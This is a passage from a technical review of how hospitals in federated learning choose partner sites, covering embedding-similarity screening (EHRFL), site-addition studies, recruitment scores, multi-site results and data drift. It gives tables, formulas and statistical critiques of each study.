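The results vary partly because some outcomes are rare. MIMIC-III-MV's test set has about 2,000 patients, about 32 of whom die within a day. With so few deaths, the AUROC for predicting death within a day has a standard error of roughly 0.04, which alone adds more than 0.003 to the uncertainty of the 12-task average. One class in the discharge task covers 0.1% of patients, or two people in this test set, and the macro average Kim and colleagues used weights that class as heavily as the common ones.

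However, the standard deviations may exaggerate the uncertainty about the effect of screening. Each run divided the records differently, and an easy test set would raise both federations' scores. If both used the same division in each run, much of the variation would cancel out in the difference between their scores. Kim and colleagues report a standard deviation for each score but not for the difference, so readers cannot tell how much cancels.

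The 15 cases also provide less evidence than 15 independent cases would. Each host has a single score with all five clients, and its three screened federations are all compared with that score. If chance lowers it, all three comparisons tend to favour screening. The screened groups are nested too, since the group of two partners contains the group of one. The whole test therefore depends on five rankings of four candidates.

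Comparing the screened groups with unscreened groups of the same size is more informative. The average over all possible groups of that size matched or beat the full federation in only four of the 15 cases. The screened group beat that average in 14 cases, by 0.003 on average. The advantage was 0.004 with one partner and 0.002 with three, because the possible groups differ less when each leaves out only one candidate. Similarity gave some information about which partners to keep, but using it improved results by only a few thousandths.

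The average over 12 tasks could hide larger effects on individual tasks. A change of 0.003 in the average could come from a change of 0.036 on one task and none on the others. A hospital that wants only to predict creatinine levels cannot tell from these results whether screening would help.

### Results for each training method

The count of 13 comes from scores averaged over the four training methods, but a host would use only one of them. The supplement gives the results for each method. The table averages scores over the five hosts, again with cosine similarity. The last two columns count the cases, out of 15, in which a smaller group did at least as well as all five clients.

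| Method | One partner | Two partners | Three partners | All four partners | Screened group | Average group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 9 | 4 |
| FedProx | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.793 | 14 | 10 |
| FedBN | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 8 | 0 |
| FedPxN | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.797 | 12 | 3 |

Overall, the screened group did at least as well in 43 of 60 cases, or 72%, compared with 87% for the averaged scores. FedProx accounts for much of the apparent benefit. It did worse than the other methods when all five clients took part, so leaving out almost any client helped, and even the average smaller group matched its five-client result in ten of 15 cases.

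Screening did not improve accuracy with FedBN, the method with the highest scores overall. Excluding one candidate left the average score unchanged, and excluding two or three lowered it by about 0.001. The average group never matched the full federation, so every client seems to have contributed something with this method, and screening limited the loss from leaving clients out.

In this test, the training method mattered at least as much as the choice of partners, although Bao and colleagues advised choosing partners first. With all five clients, switching from FedProx to FedBN raised the average score by 0.005, more than screening did under any method. FedBN keeps normalisation layers local, which may have handled some of the mismatch between record systems that screening would otherwise have avoided, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

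### Correlation between similarity and a client's effect

Kim and colleagues also looked at whether more similar candidates help the host more. They measured each candidate's effect with a leave-one-out comparison, which used the local-only model as the baseline when the candidate was the only partner.

They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between these effects and the similarity scores. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over the four training methods, it was 0.425 for cosine similarity, −0.425 for Euclidean distance and −0.415 for KL divergence. The last two are negative because a larger distance means less similarity.

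Kendall's rank correlation, which was 0.296 for cosine similarity, is easier to interpret. If one picks two of the measured effects at random, ignoring ties, the more similar candidate has the larger effect about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is useful to a host with no other information, but many individual comparisons would still be wrong.

The correlation for cosine similarity was 0.453 when the candidate was the only partner and 0.394 when it joined three others. The correlation for KL divergence weakened more, from −0.514 to −0.329. In theory, a client's effect depends on which other clients are present, so a score that compares only the host and one candidate should predict that effect less well in a larger group. A candidate's effect is also smaller in a larger group, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance.

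Each training method contributes 480 data points to the correlation, but these come from only 20 combinations of a host and a candidate, repeated with different partners or random seeds. For 20 independent points, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level. However, noise in the 480 measured effects weakens the correlation, which would probably have been stronger if Kim and colleagues had first averaged the repeated measurements for each combination.

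The correlation also pools all five hosts, so it mixes differences between hosts with differences among each host's candidates. Only the latter matter for screening, because a host chooses only among its own candidates. The hosts differed in average benefit, since MIMIC-III-MV gained from partners while MIMIC-III-CV lost. Each host also trained its own encoder, which may produce generally higher or lower similarity scores.

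A positive correlation also does not show that dissimilar candidates do harm, since all the candidates could help, with the similar ones helping more. Kim and colleagues allow for this when they say that screening removes clients that contribute "marginally or negatively". The distinction matters to a host because a client that helps slightly is worth keeping if its data are free, but a harmful client is not worth keeping even then.

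### What five clients can show

Three of the five clients come from one hospital and the other two from one database, so eight of the 20 combinations of host and candidate share a source. The correlation might therefore mostly reflect clients from the same source helping each other.

The two sources are easy to tell apart without embeddings. The share of patients who died within a day was almost the same at every client, between 1.6% and 1.8%. But one category of diagnosis applied to 28% to 69% of patients at the three Boston clients and 11% at each of the eICU clients. A gap that large across whole intensive-care populations probably comes at least partly from how the databases record diagnoses.

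With FedAvg, the most similar candidate was also the best single partner for all five hosts. If each host had picked one of its four candidates at random, all five would have picked the best partner about once in a thousand attempts. This looks like strong evidence for using embedding similarity to choose partners.

Suppose, however, that the best partner always came from the host's own source, and each host picked a partner from that source at random. The two eICU hosts would always be right, because each has only one such candidate. The three Boston hosts each have two, so each would be right half the time. All five choices would be correct one time in eight. Embeddings may have done better than this rule, but only the three Boston choices could provide evidence of that, and the rule needs no embeddings.

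The only selection criteria Kim and colleagues compared were variations on embedding similarity, so they did not test EHRFL against such a rule. They mention outcome frequencies, summary statistics of the inputs and performance measures as alternatives, but leave a systematic comparison to future work. Their results show that embedding similarity beat the average choice in this setting, but they do not show that a host needs embeddings to choose well.

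A more demanding test would use many individual hospitals from a single database. All the candidates would share a record system, so the scores would have to reflect differences between patients or treatment. The test would also include small hospitals, for which the privacy noise in EHRFL could matter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they used only intensive-care records, so outpatient and emergency departments remain untested, and that they did not check the quality of the data or clean it.

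### Comparing averages or individual patients

An average can hide differences between groups of patients, so Kim and colleagues also ranked the candidates by comparing individual patients, using three measures. For cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, they compared each of the host's patients with each of the candidate's and averaged the results. The third measure, precision, counts how many patients from one set fall close to patients in the other.

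They conclude that comparing averages is more robust. Their supplement supports this with results averaged across the three patient-level measures, which matched or beat the full federation in 7.67 of 15 cases with FedAvg, 12.67 with FedProx, 7.33 with FedBN and 9.33 with FedPxN. The total is 37 of 60 cases, compared with 43 for averaged embeddings.

Counting each measure separately, from the same results, gives a different picture:

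| What the host compares | FedAvg | FedProx | FedBN | FedPxN | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, with any of the three measures | 9 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 43 |
| Individual patients, cosine similarity | 7 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 36 |
| Individual patients, Euclidean distance | 6 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 31 |
| Individual patients, precision | 10 | 13 | 9 | 12 | 44 |

Precision did as well as averaging, and the other two patient-level measures lowered the combined figure. An earlier version of the paper instead counted how often screening found a group that scored as high as the best group of its size. Precision and cosine similarity between averages tied on that test too, at 39 of 60 cases each.

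The difference between 43 and 44 has no practical meaning and does not show which approach is better. For 14 of the 15 combinations of host and group size, precision and the cosine similarity of averages led to identical scores with all four training methods, so they almost certainly selected the same partners. The scores differ only where MIMIC-IV had to exclude one of its four candidates. In that case, precision's choice scored higher with FedAvg (0.815 against 0.811) and FedBN (0.815 against 0.813), lower with FedProx (0.810 against 0.813), and the same with FedPxN.

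The poor results for the other two patient-level measures probably come from the way they combine distances. If h̄ and s̄ are the average embeddings of the host and the candidate, the average squared distance between their patients is

‖h̄ − s̄‖² + V_h + V_s,

where V_h and V_s are the average squared distances of each side's patients from their own average. V_h is the same for every candidate, but V_s penalises candidates with varied patients. Suppose V_h = 1. A candidate with exactly the same mix of patients as the host gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A candidate whose average is 0.5 away, but whose patients vary half as much, gets 0.25 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.75 and ranks higher, although it is a worse match.

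Kim and colleagues averaged ordinary distances rather than squared ones, but these also tend to favour candidates whose patients are similar to one another. Average cosine similarity does too, because it tends to be higher when a candidate's embeddings point in similar directions. Precision avoids this particular problem because it measures only whether patients have close counterparts in the other set.

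The supplement therefore does not show that averages generally identify better partners than individual embeddings do. The stronger argument for averages is privacy. On these five clients, a host using averages could choose nearly the same partners as one using precision, without seeing any individual patient's embedding. The result might differ for a specialist clinic, because an average can hide the patients the clinic needs, but none of the five clients was a specialist clinic.

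## Other hospital studies of choosing or combining sites

EHRFL's five clients came from only two sources, so its similarity scores may have reflected little more than each client's source. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) compared 12 hospitals from a single database, eICU. It pooled the hospitals' records instead of training a federated model, so its results show the effect of adding another hospital's data without any side effects of averaging models.

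### Adding one hospital's records to another's

Shen and colleagues trained models to predict death in intensive care. Each hospital supplied 1,500 stays for training and 400 for testing. For each host hospital, they trained a model on its own records alone and then with one other hospital's records added, giving 132 pairs of host and added hospital.

Adding another hospital's records did not always help. With logistic regression, the records of hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. The paper shows all the pairs on a heat map but does not report how many were harmful. Small losses are hard to distinguish from chance. In most of these hospitals, 5% to 10% of patients died, so a test set contains 20 to 40 deaths and a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05. Averaging over 25 splits of the data and testing both models on the same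 patients reduce this error, but probably not enough to make a change of 0.01 reliable.

Shen and colleagues explain such losses with a lemma about a host that uses up one source of records before adding the next. They measure the distance between the training data and the target with an f-divergence, of which KL divergence is one example. According to the lemma, adding a source moves the training data further from the target if the source is sufficiently further from the target than the enlarged dataset is. A sufficient margin is needed because sources can offset each other, like the two clients with opposite biases in the theory section.

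The lemma is little help in choosing a hospital. If the host's own records already match its target, the distance starts near zero, and almost any outside records will increase it. The lemma also accounts only for the harm of adding data, not for the reduction in chance error.

### Which measure predicted the effect

A host would want to predict how adding another hospital's data will affect its model before training. Differences between hospitals in patients' age, sex and race, or in their death rates, did not correlate significantly with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another. The best predictor was a score from a logistic regression that, like FedCollab's classifier, is trained to identify which hospital a record came from. The score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the correct hospital for the outside hospital's records, so a higher score means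 the two hospitals' data differ more.

This score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model trained only on the outside hospital's records replaced the host's own model. Giving the classifier the recorded outcome as well as the inputs made no difference. A host needs to know the effect of adding the outside hospital's records to its own, and that effect had a correlation of 0.47 with the change in AUROC from replacing the model. If the score predicts the effect of adding records only through its relationship with that change, its correlation with the effect is about −0.30 × 0.47 = −0.14, which would explain 2% of the variation. The published significance levels also overstate the evidence, because the 132 pairs reuse the same 12 hospitals and are not independent.

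Estimating the score would require only a small sample from a candidate site, because scores from 100 records had a correlation of 0.97 with scores from 2,000.

### The three closest and the three furthest hospitals

Shen and colleagues then used the score to choose three hospitals at once for two hosts, 443 and 199. The table gives the results for hospital 199 with logistic regression.

| Training data | AUROC at hospital 199 |
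|---|---|
| Its own records | 0.842 |
| Plus the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three furthest hospitals | 0.826 |

The three closest hospitals also gave the best result for hospital 443. With an LSTM, a type of neural network, even the three furthest slightly improved that hospital's result. Shen and colleagues link this to the common belief that neural networks benefit more from extra data.

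The two hosts had the same three closest hospitals and shared two of the three furthest, so they provide less evidence than two hosts with different lists would. Some hospitals' records may be more useful to any host, regardless of how similar they are. Hospital 73, one of the two distant hospitals they shared, had a death rate of only 1.9%, so its 1,500 training records contained about 29 deaths, compared with 75 to 150 at most of the others. A model learns little about dying patients from so few deaths. A fairer test would give every host its own list of close and distant hospitals and match the number of deaths.

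A higher AUROC also did not mean better predictions for every group of patients. When hospital 199 added the three closest hospitals, accuracy in its worst-served group fell from 75% to 50%, while at hospital 443 it rose from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues suspect that the groups were too small for these figures to be reliable.

Their clearest example of harm comes from outside medicine, where the samples were larger. They predicted income levels in South Dakota from 4,000 census records and then added 12,000 records from California. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points for four of five types of model and did not drop significantly for the fifth, XGBoost. Records from Louisiana were as useful as a mixture from states near South Dakota, so geographical closeness would have been a poor basis for choosing which records to add.

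### Recruiting hospitals by their outcomes and size

A classifier of origin needs individual records from both hospitals, or joint training. The recruitment method that Scheltjens and colleagues propose in *Client Recruitment for Federated Learning in ICU Length of Stay Prediction* asks for much less. To predict how long patients will stay in intensive care, each candidate reports its number of stays and how many of them fall into each of ten bands, from under a day to over two weeks. The server then gives hospital k the score

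νₖ = γ₁ Σⱼ |Pⱼ − Pₖⱼ| + γ₂/√nₖ,

where Pⱼ is the share of all stays in band j, Pₖⱼ is the share at hospital k, nₖ is its number of stays, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. A low score indicates a large hospital with typical outcomes. The server ranks the hospitals from the lowest score to the highest and recruits them in that order until their scores add up to a set fraction of the total. With a fraction of 10%, it recruited 54 of 189 eICU hospitals.

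The first section's three hospitals show how such a rule can drop the host. Suppose that 10% of patients die at hospital A, 12% at B and 20% at C. Since C has 60% of the patients, the overall rate is 16.4%. With death and survival as the two bands and both weights at 0.5, the scores are 0.042 for C, 0.055 for B and 0.075 for A, where the lowest is best. The server would recruit C first and A last, even if A were the host. A host could adapt the rule by comparing candidates' outcomes with its own instead of the overall ones. If A were the host, this would put B ahead of C.

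Scheltjens and colleagues tested their models on patients from all 189 hospitals. The table shows the results for one of their two types of neural network. Training minimises the logarithmic error.

| Hospitals in the federation | Hospitals training per round | Average error (days) | Logarithmic error | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 189 | 189 | 2.26 | 0.33 | 5,231 |
| All 189 | 19, at random | 2.26 | 0.41 | 1,469 |
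| 54 recruited | 54 | 2.27 | 0.37 | 3,359 |
| 54 recruited | 5, at random | 2.21 | 0.37 | 965 |

Recruitment improved on a random draw of hospitals but not on using every hospital's data. It lowered the logarithmic error from 0.41 to 0.37 when only a tenth of the hospitals trained in each round, but raised it from 0.33 to 0.37 when every hospital in the federation did. The other type of network showed the same pattern.

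The time saved may not carry over to a real federation. The simulation ran as a single process, so training with fewer hospitals and records took less time. Real hospitals train at the same time, and each round lasts until the slowest one finishes. Since the rule tends to select hospitals with many records, it could leave out many small hospitals without shortening the rounds.

The outcome frequencies may also have contributed little. The logarithmic error was 0.40 when Scheltjens and colleagues ranked hospitals almost entirely by outcomes, 0.39 when they ranked them almost entirely by size, and 0.37 when they weighted the two equally. These differences were no larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.03 to 0.05.

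*Target informed client recruitment for efficient federated learning in healthcare* (Scheltjens, Wamba Momo and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, adds a third term to the score for how quickly a hospital's hardware can process its records. This version recruited 47 of the 189 hospitals, and 29 of 100 clients in a second test on chest X-rays. Training took a quarter to a third as long as ordinary federated training, with similar or better results.

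The excluded clients could still use the finished model. After one more round of training on their own data, it worked at least as well for them as for the clients that had taken part. This gives excluded clients a way to benefit from a federation with little extra training, but it does not establish that they gained anything over a local-only model, a comparison that the group's first study had left to future work.

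### What a candidate has to disclose

EHRFL requires a candidate to prepare its records, run the host's model and share a noisy average embedding. The recruitment method needs only a table of counts that most hospitals could produce from their administrative records. Its later version also needs the speed of each hospital's hardware.

Counts are also easier to protect than average embeddings. Scheltjens and colleagues added no noise in their first study, and in a small hospital a count of one in the longest band could point to a particular patient. But because one patient's presence changes only one count, by one, differential privacy at ε = 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.4 patients per count. A hospital with 100 patients would report each share with an error of about 1.4 percentage points, whereas EHRFL's noise would nearly obscure the hospital's average embedding.

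However, outcome counts contain no information about the patients themselves, so two hospitals with the same lengths of stay could treat entirely different illnesses. In the test by Shen and colleagues, differences in death rates did not predict how well a model would transfer, partly because a model can get the overall death rate wrong and still have a good AUROC. A difference in outcome frequencies would do more to make predictions of length of stay in days less accurate, so the counts may be more useful for that task.

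### Which sites gained and which lost

Neither recruitment study compared any hospital's result with what it could have achieved alone, but two multi-site studies did so for at least some of their sites. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a federation with the records of 22,234 people with HIV from six sites in Latin America and the Caribbean. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* (Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues, 2025) ran a real federation of three sites to train a model that outlines lesions on brain scans.

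Two more studies are relevant to choosing sites by size or speed. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours. In *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging*, Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) divided scans from one Alzheimer's study among artificial sites.

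| Study | Federation | Was any site worse off than alone? | Did anyone try leaving sites out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Simulated, with six real sites | No clear loss, but the largest site gained almost nothing | No |
| Hindawi and colleagues | Real, with three sites | One site was, on the main measure; no comparison for the other two | No |
| Zenk and colleagues | Simulated, with data from 23 real sites | No comparison | Yes, mainly to save time |
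| Kurian and colleagues | Simulated, with artificial sites | No comparison | No |

In the HIV study, the site in Haiti had 13,456 patients, or 61% of the total. Federated training barely improved predictions of death or tuberculosis there, but it improved them much more at the sites in Mexico and Honduras, which each had between 283 and 1,424 patients. Haiti had about the same weight in the average as hospital C in the first section's example, and it differed from the other countries in HIV prevalence, treatment resources and how staff collected the data. The smaller sites still gained, so a large and unusual client does not necessarily harm the others.

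To separate the effect of size from that of mismatched data, Jackson and colleagues also shuffled all the patients at random among six artificial sites of the original sizes. Small sites again tended to gain more, but their gains differed from those of the real sites. In predicting death within a year, one Honduran site gained much more than the other, although both were small. Jackson and colleagues attribute such differences to the mix of patients. Chance could also explain the gap between the Honduran sites, which recorded only 11 and 13 deaths. A third of the patients were used for testing, which means about four deaths per site. Jackson and colleagues repeated the split 250 times, which reduces the influence of any one split but reuses the same few deaths.

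For death within a year, the overall AUROC rose from 0.747 with site-specific models to 0.757 with FedAvg. The first figure may understate how well the local models performed at their own sites, because it comes from ranking patients from all six sites together, with each site's patients scored by that site's model. If one site's model tended to give higher risks than another's, the combined ranking would be less accurate even if each model ranked its own site's patients well.

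In the multiple sclerosis study, the federated model did clearly worse than the local-only model at site A. Site A, a set of scans from an earlier trial by the drug company Roche, had 105 cases for training and validation. Site B, a Swiss medical centre, had 247, and site C, a German one, had 28. The main measure was the Dice score, the overlap between the model's outline of the lesions and an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match. On site A's test cases, the local-only model scored 0.88 and the federated model 0.80. The federated model found slightly more of the lesion tissue, 89% compared with 85%, but 26% of what it marked was not lesion, compared with 10% for the local model.

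The federated model scored even lower at the other sites, 0.71 at B and 0.66 at C. Site A had the best result in the federation but was also the only site known to have lost by joining. A host cannot use its partners' scores to judge whether it has gained, because some sites' scans are harder to outline than others. Hindawi and colleagues did not train local models at B and C. They note that comparing local and federated models takes machine-learning expertise at every site, which taking part in the federated training did not require.

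### Mismatched data or the method of averaging

A federated model can do worse than a local one because the other sites' data are unsuitable, or because averaging separately trained models loses some of the useful information in the data. Excluding dissimilar sites addresses both problems, but a better training method might solve the second without discarding any data.

Jackson and colleagues had all the records in one place, so they could distinguish harm caused by dissimilar records from harm caused by the way federated methods combine them. They sorted the Brazilian patients into three clusters and created artificial sites, ranging from identical mixtures of patients to one cluster per site. FedAvg and FedProx got worse as the sites became more different, and site-specific models became preferable when the differences were very large. A model trained on the pooled records did best throughout.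 The dissimilar records were therefore still useful on average, and most of the damage came from the way the federated methods combined them. These results are averaged over the artificial sites, so pooling may still have harmed one of them.

Further training of the shared model at each site (local fine-tuning) recovered some of the loss in predicting death within three years. It raised FedAvg's score from 0.736, no better than site-specific models, to 0.742, close to the pooled model's 0.743. For cancer, fine-tuning lowered FedAvg's score from 0.846 to 0.841.

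The cause of site A's loss in the multiple sclerosis study is less certain. Privacy rules prevented Hindawi and colleagues from pooling the scans, so they had no pooled model for comparison. Site A used scanners from three manufacturers, while the other sites used scanners from one, and experts at different sites may have drawn lesion borders differently. Site B also supplied 65% of the training and validation cases, so its data would dominate the averaged model.

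But some results suggest that the training method was the cause. Performance dropped abruptly when the sites trained for more than one pass over their data between averaging steps, and training for more rounds helped some sites and hurt others. Retraining without site B or without site C would have shown whether either site was responsible for the harm, but not whether its data or the averaging caused it.

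### Leaving out sites for speed, and the value of a large site

The FeTS challenge is the only one of the four multi-site studies in which anyone left sites out. In its first task, teams used scans of 1,251 patients to design ways to select sites and combine their models. The organisers simulated the time each round would take in a real federation and stopped training after one simulated week. Sites with many scans were the slowest but also had the most data to learn from, so the teams had to decide how often to wait for them.

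Five of the seven teams trained on only some of the sites in at least some rounds. The winning team always used the six largest. The runner-up alternated between using every site and dropping the slow ones. Others drew four or six sites at random, or randomly dropped large ones. All five reported that selecting sites sped up training without reducing accuracy, and sometimes improved accuracy. Zenk and colleagues suggest that random selection gives small sites more influence, since large sites outweigh them when every site takes part.

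The ranking is weaker evidence that selection improves accuracy. A third of each team's score depended on how quickly its model improved, which rewards skipping slow sites. The teams also used different formulas for weighting the models, and the third-place team used every site in every round.

None of the teams chose sites for their similarity to a target, so the challenge did not test similarity screening. The winner's rule also shows the risk of counting clients instead of hospitals. The winning team developed its method on a version of the data in which the organisers had split each of the five largest institutions into three equal parts. The six largest "sites" in that version may therefore have come from just two institutions.

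The last-placed team's method adjusts the shared model only in directions that do not make it worse for any site, while staying close to FedAvg's weights. The team itself found that this did worse than FedAvg. This is only one competition entry, but it suggests that avoiding harm to any site can slow learning for the group.

Kurian and colleagues studied the effect of site size without deliberately mismatching the sites' data. They trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and gave every artificial site a similar mix of patients and healthy people. With 800 scans in total, training on eight sites of 100 scans each gave an AUROC of about 0.86, while training on one site of 450 and seven of 50 gave about 0.90. The gap shrank as the total number of scans increased.

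Kurian and colleagues suggest that the large site trains a better model, which then guides training at the small sites. A simpler possibility is that a site with 450 scans makes more training steps per round, so the shared model learns more before each averaging step. Either way, the result supports giving weight to a candidate's size, as the recruitment score does. For a small host, one large partner may be more useful than several small ones with as many scans in total. But the large partner has less reason to join, as the results for Haiti illustrate.

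### What running a real federation involves

The effort needed to join a federation varies widely, and it is one of the main arguments for screening candidates first. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* describes training between the university hospitals of Essen, Cologne and Leipzig, with a central server in Darmstadt. Starting a simple client took two lines of code and a short configuration file. In the second task of the FeTS challenge, the organisers sent 41 finished models to 32 institutions for testing. Setting up the software took several weeks of emails, log files and video calls, and technical problems still prevented five institutions from running all the models.

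That second task also revealed labelling errors, which no comparison of inputs can detect. The organisers inspected the expert outlines for 1,201 of the test patients and found major errors in 125, or about 10%. In 43 cases, the annotator had marked blood as growing tumour.

As a partial remedy, Zenk and colleagues compared the experts' outlines with those of a strong existing model and sorted the cases by how well the two agreed. The 20% of cases with the least agreement contained 54% of the major errors. A host could ask candidates to run its local-only model in the same way and report how often its output differs from their records. Frequent differences could come from labelling errors, different definitions or patients unlike those the model was trained on, so someone at the candidate site would still have to look at the cases.

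The multiple sclerosis federation set conditions for security and image quality, but not for how similar the sites' data were. Each site needed a secret token to connect, and software checked its scans for noise, artefacts and a resolution close to 1 mm. The sites also shared "fingerprints" of their data, including image sizes, spacing and brightness, which Hindawi and colleagues used to configure the network. The same figures could have been used for a rough comparison of the sites before training, without any further disclosure.

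## What happens when the data or the group of candidates changes

Similarity screening compares each candidate with the host once, before training, but a hospital may use the resulting model for years. During that time, the host's or a candidate's data can change, which is called drift. The host can also retrain its encoder, which changes the numbers that represent each patient. Candidates can also join or leave, which directly changes some scores and affects how useful a given partner is.

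Standard federated learning assumes fixed data distributions, as Hamedi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2025) point out in *Federated Continual Learning*, a survey of federated methods for changing data. Only two of the more than 60 methods in their main table involve health data.

### When the host's patients change

Suppose the host's average embedding is (1, 0). The host scores two candidates by cosine similarity, admits A and excludes B. A few years later, the host is treating different patients and its average has moved to (0.4, 0.9), but neither candidate has changed.

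| Candidate | Average embedding | Original score | Score after the host's drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.95, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| B | (0.3, 0.95) | 0.30 | 0.99 |

If similarity is a good guide, the excluded hospital, B, is now the useful one. The host can find this out easily, because it already has both candidates' averages and only has to recalculate its own. Switching to B takes more work, because B still has to sign contracts and prepare its records. Dropping A also does not remove A's earlier influence from the model's weights.

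Drift in a candidate's data is harder to notice, because only the candidate sees its new records. A client that takes part in training can send a new average at any time, but a rejected hospital has no reason to keep the software running. If its patients come to resemble the host's, the host will not know unless it asks again.

Recalculating the averages does not reveal concept shift, which would occur if, for example, the host started counting deaths in hospices. *FedDAA* (2025) calls such a change over time "real drift" and treats it separately from changes in the inputs or in how often each outcome occurs. A host needs recent records with known outcomes to detect real drift.

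### How hospital records drift

A change in record-keeping can look like a change in patients. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. They trained models on each year's records to predict death, then tested them on the records from every year. Although they had mapped the ICD-9 and ICD-10 diagnosis codes to shared chapters, the data still fell into two groups of years, before and after the hospital moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10, which has about five times as many codes.

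The models' performance fell into matching groups, and the match was statistically significant. But consecutive years are not independent, so any other one-time change around 2015 would have matched too. The database also obscures exact dates, so a record's year may be off by one.

Changes in the patients' measurements can be much smaller. Seidi, Roy and Das (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers*, compared vital signs from 2008–2010 with those from 2020–2022 in the same database. The average heart rate fell from 84.9 to 83.9 beats per minute. With about 40,000 stays, the drop is clearly not due to chance, but it is only about 0.06 standard deviations.

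The break-even rule from the theory section shows when such a gap matters. A host estimating its current average heart rate would gain from adding 900 old records if it had only 100 recent ones, but would do better without them if it had 1,000.

The average breathing rate hardly changed (19.3 and 19.4 breaths per minute), but its standard deviation fell from 5.7 to 4.2. Seidi and colleagues suggest that a change in charting or in the mix of patients explains the drop. A host that compared only average breathing rates would have missed the drop.

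Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for drift in the records of 143,049 patients on general wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector compares a mortality model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones. It works without data on which patients died, which is useful because outcomes arrive late.

The detector found shifts at one hospital when the numbers of two kinds of blood test changed. It found none at two other hospitals that had switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, so a host cannot assume that every known change in practice requires rescoring. The result also depends on the period compared. The detector found no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but it found one in April 2020 when it used a rolling 14-day window.

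Hospitals can also monitor embeddings without sharing them. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system at two British hospital trusts that converts chest X-rays to embeddings on site and flags unusual ones. Most of the flagged images had quality problems. The system sets its cutoff for unusual images from the same images it checks, in a way that flags somewhat less than 10% of them whether or not anything has changed. The test is therefore better evidence that such monitoring is practical than that it detects drift.

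It also showed how easily a hospital can lose the data it needs to rescore. Results for the images came from only one trust, because the software kept the underlying data for only 30 days and the team extracted the other trust's data too late. The lead author and one other author work for the company that makes the platform.

### When to compare again, and on which records

An average over many months of records is precise but out of date, while an average over the last few weeks is current but noisy. Suppose a hospital sees n patients a month, individual values vary around the true average with variance s², and that average moves by g each month. An average over the last h months has a variance of s²/(nh). Its records are h/2 months old on average, so it lags the present by gh/2. The expected squared error is

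s²/(nh) + g²h²/4,

which is smallest when h³ = 2s²/(ng²). With s = 1 and g = 0.02, the best period is about 3.7 months for a hospital with 100 patients a month and 1.7 months for one with 1,000. Large hospitals can therefore follow changes more closely.

Dorn, Vishovan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Drift*, found the same cube-root relation for a single client, up to a constant, and extended it to federations in which clients drift at different speeds. They assume a model for everyone, not for one host. In their solution, each client trains on a period of its own, proportional to

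√(wσ²/(λγ)),

where w is the client's weight, σ² the noise in its gradients, λ the rate at which it gets new records and γ its speed of drift. Other things being equal, a client that drifts a quarter as fast should use records from a period twice as long. A single period for all clients would make a stable hospital discard useful records because another hospital was changing quickly.

In a test on temperature data, separate periods cut the excess error in December by about half compared with the best shared period. They also helped in a simulated network of clinics, but by less when Dorn and colleagues used their practical training algorithm instead of exact minimisation. The researchers do not claim that separate periods are always better.

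A host can rescore at fixed intervals or wait for a sign of drift. Subasri and colleagues compared the two approaches for updating a model and found that updates triggered by a detected shift did better. Their best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of records, with 1,000 hospital stays for the drift test. These settings may not suit the choice of partners, since adding a hospital takes far longer than retraining a model.

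*FedDAG* (2026), a method that sorts clients into groups, limits the work by rescoring only the client that has changed. It tracks the class proportions in each client's data. When these shift significantly, the client recomputes its data and gradient summaries, and the server reassesses the client's group without restarting the training. This trigger would miss a change in the inputs that left the class proportions unchanged, such as a new scanner or a new way of recording blood tests.

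Updating the averages in EHRFL would take little computation, because each candidate would only run the encoder over its recent patients and send one average. Privacy is a larger concern, since every published average reveals a little more about the patients in it. For a hospital with 1,000 patients a year, embeddings of 128 numbers and EHRFL's privacy settings, the noise added to a single average over a year's patients has a length of about 0.055. If the hospital publishes an average over the latest 12 months every quarter, each patient appears in four averages, and keeping the same overall privacy guarantee takes twice the noise, or about 0.11.

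The hospital could use only each quarter's new patients, so only returning patients would appear twice. But each average would then cover 250 people, and the noise would have a length of 0.22. The method already makes small hospitals look more different from the host, and frequent rescoring increases this effect.

### Tests of repeated comparison

Nobody appears to have tested embedding screening over time. That would mean scoring the candidates, excluding some, waiting for the data to change, and checking whether the excluded ones were still the least useful. Kim and colleagues treated different periods at the Boston hospital as separate clients but did not follow any client's score over time. DIC-KT remeasures contributions in every round, but only for clients that have already joined.

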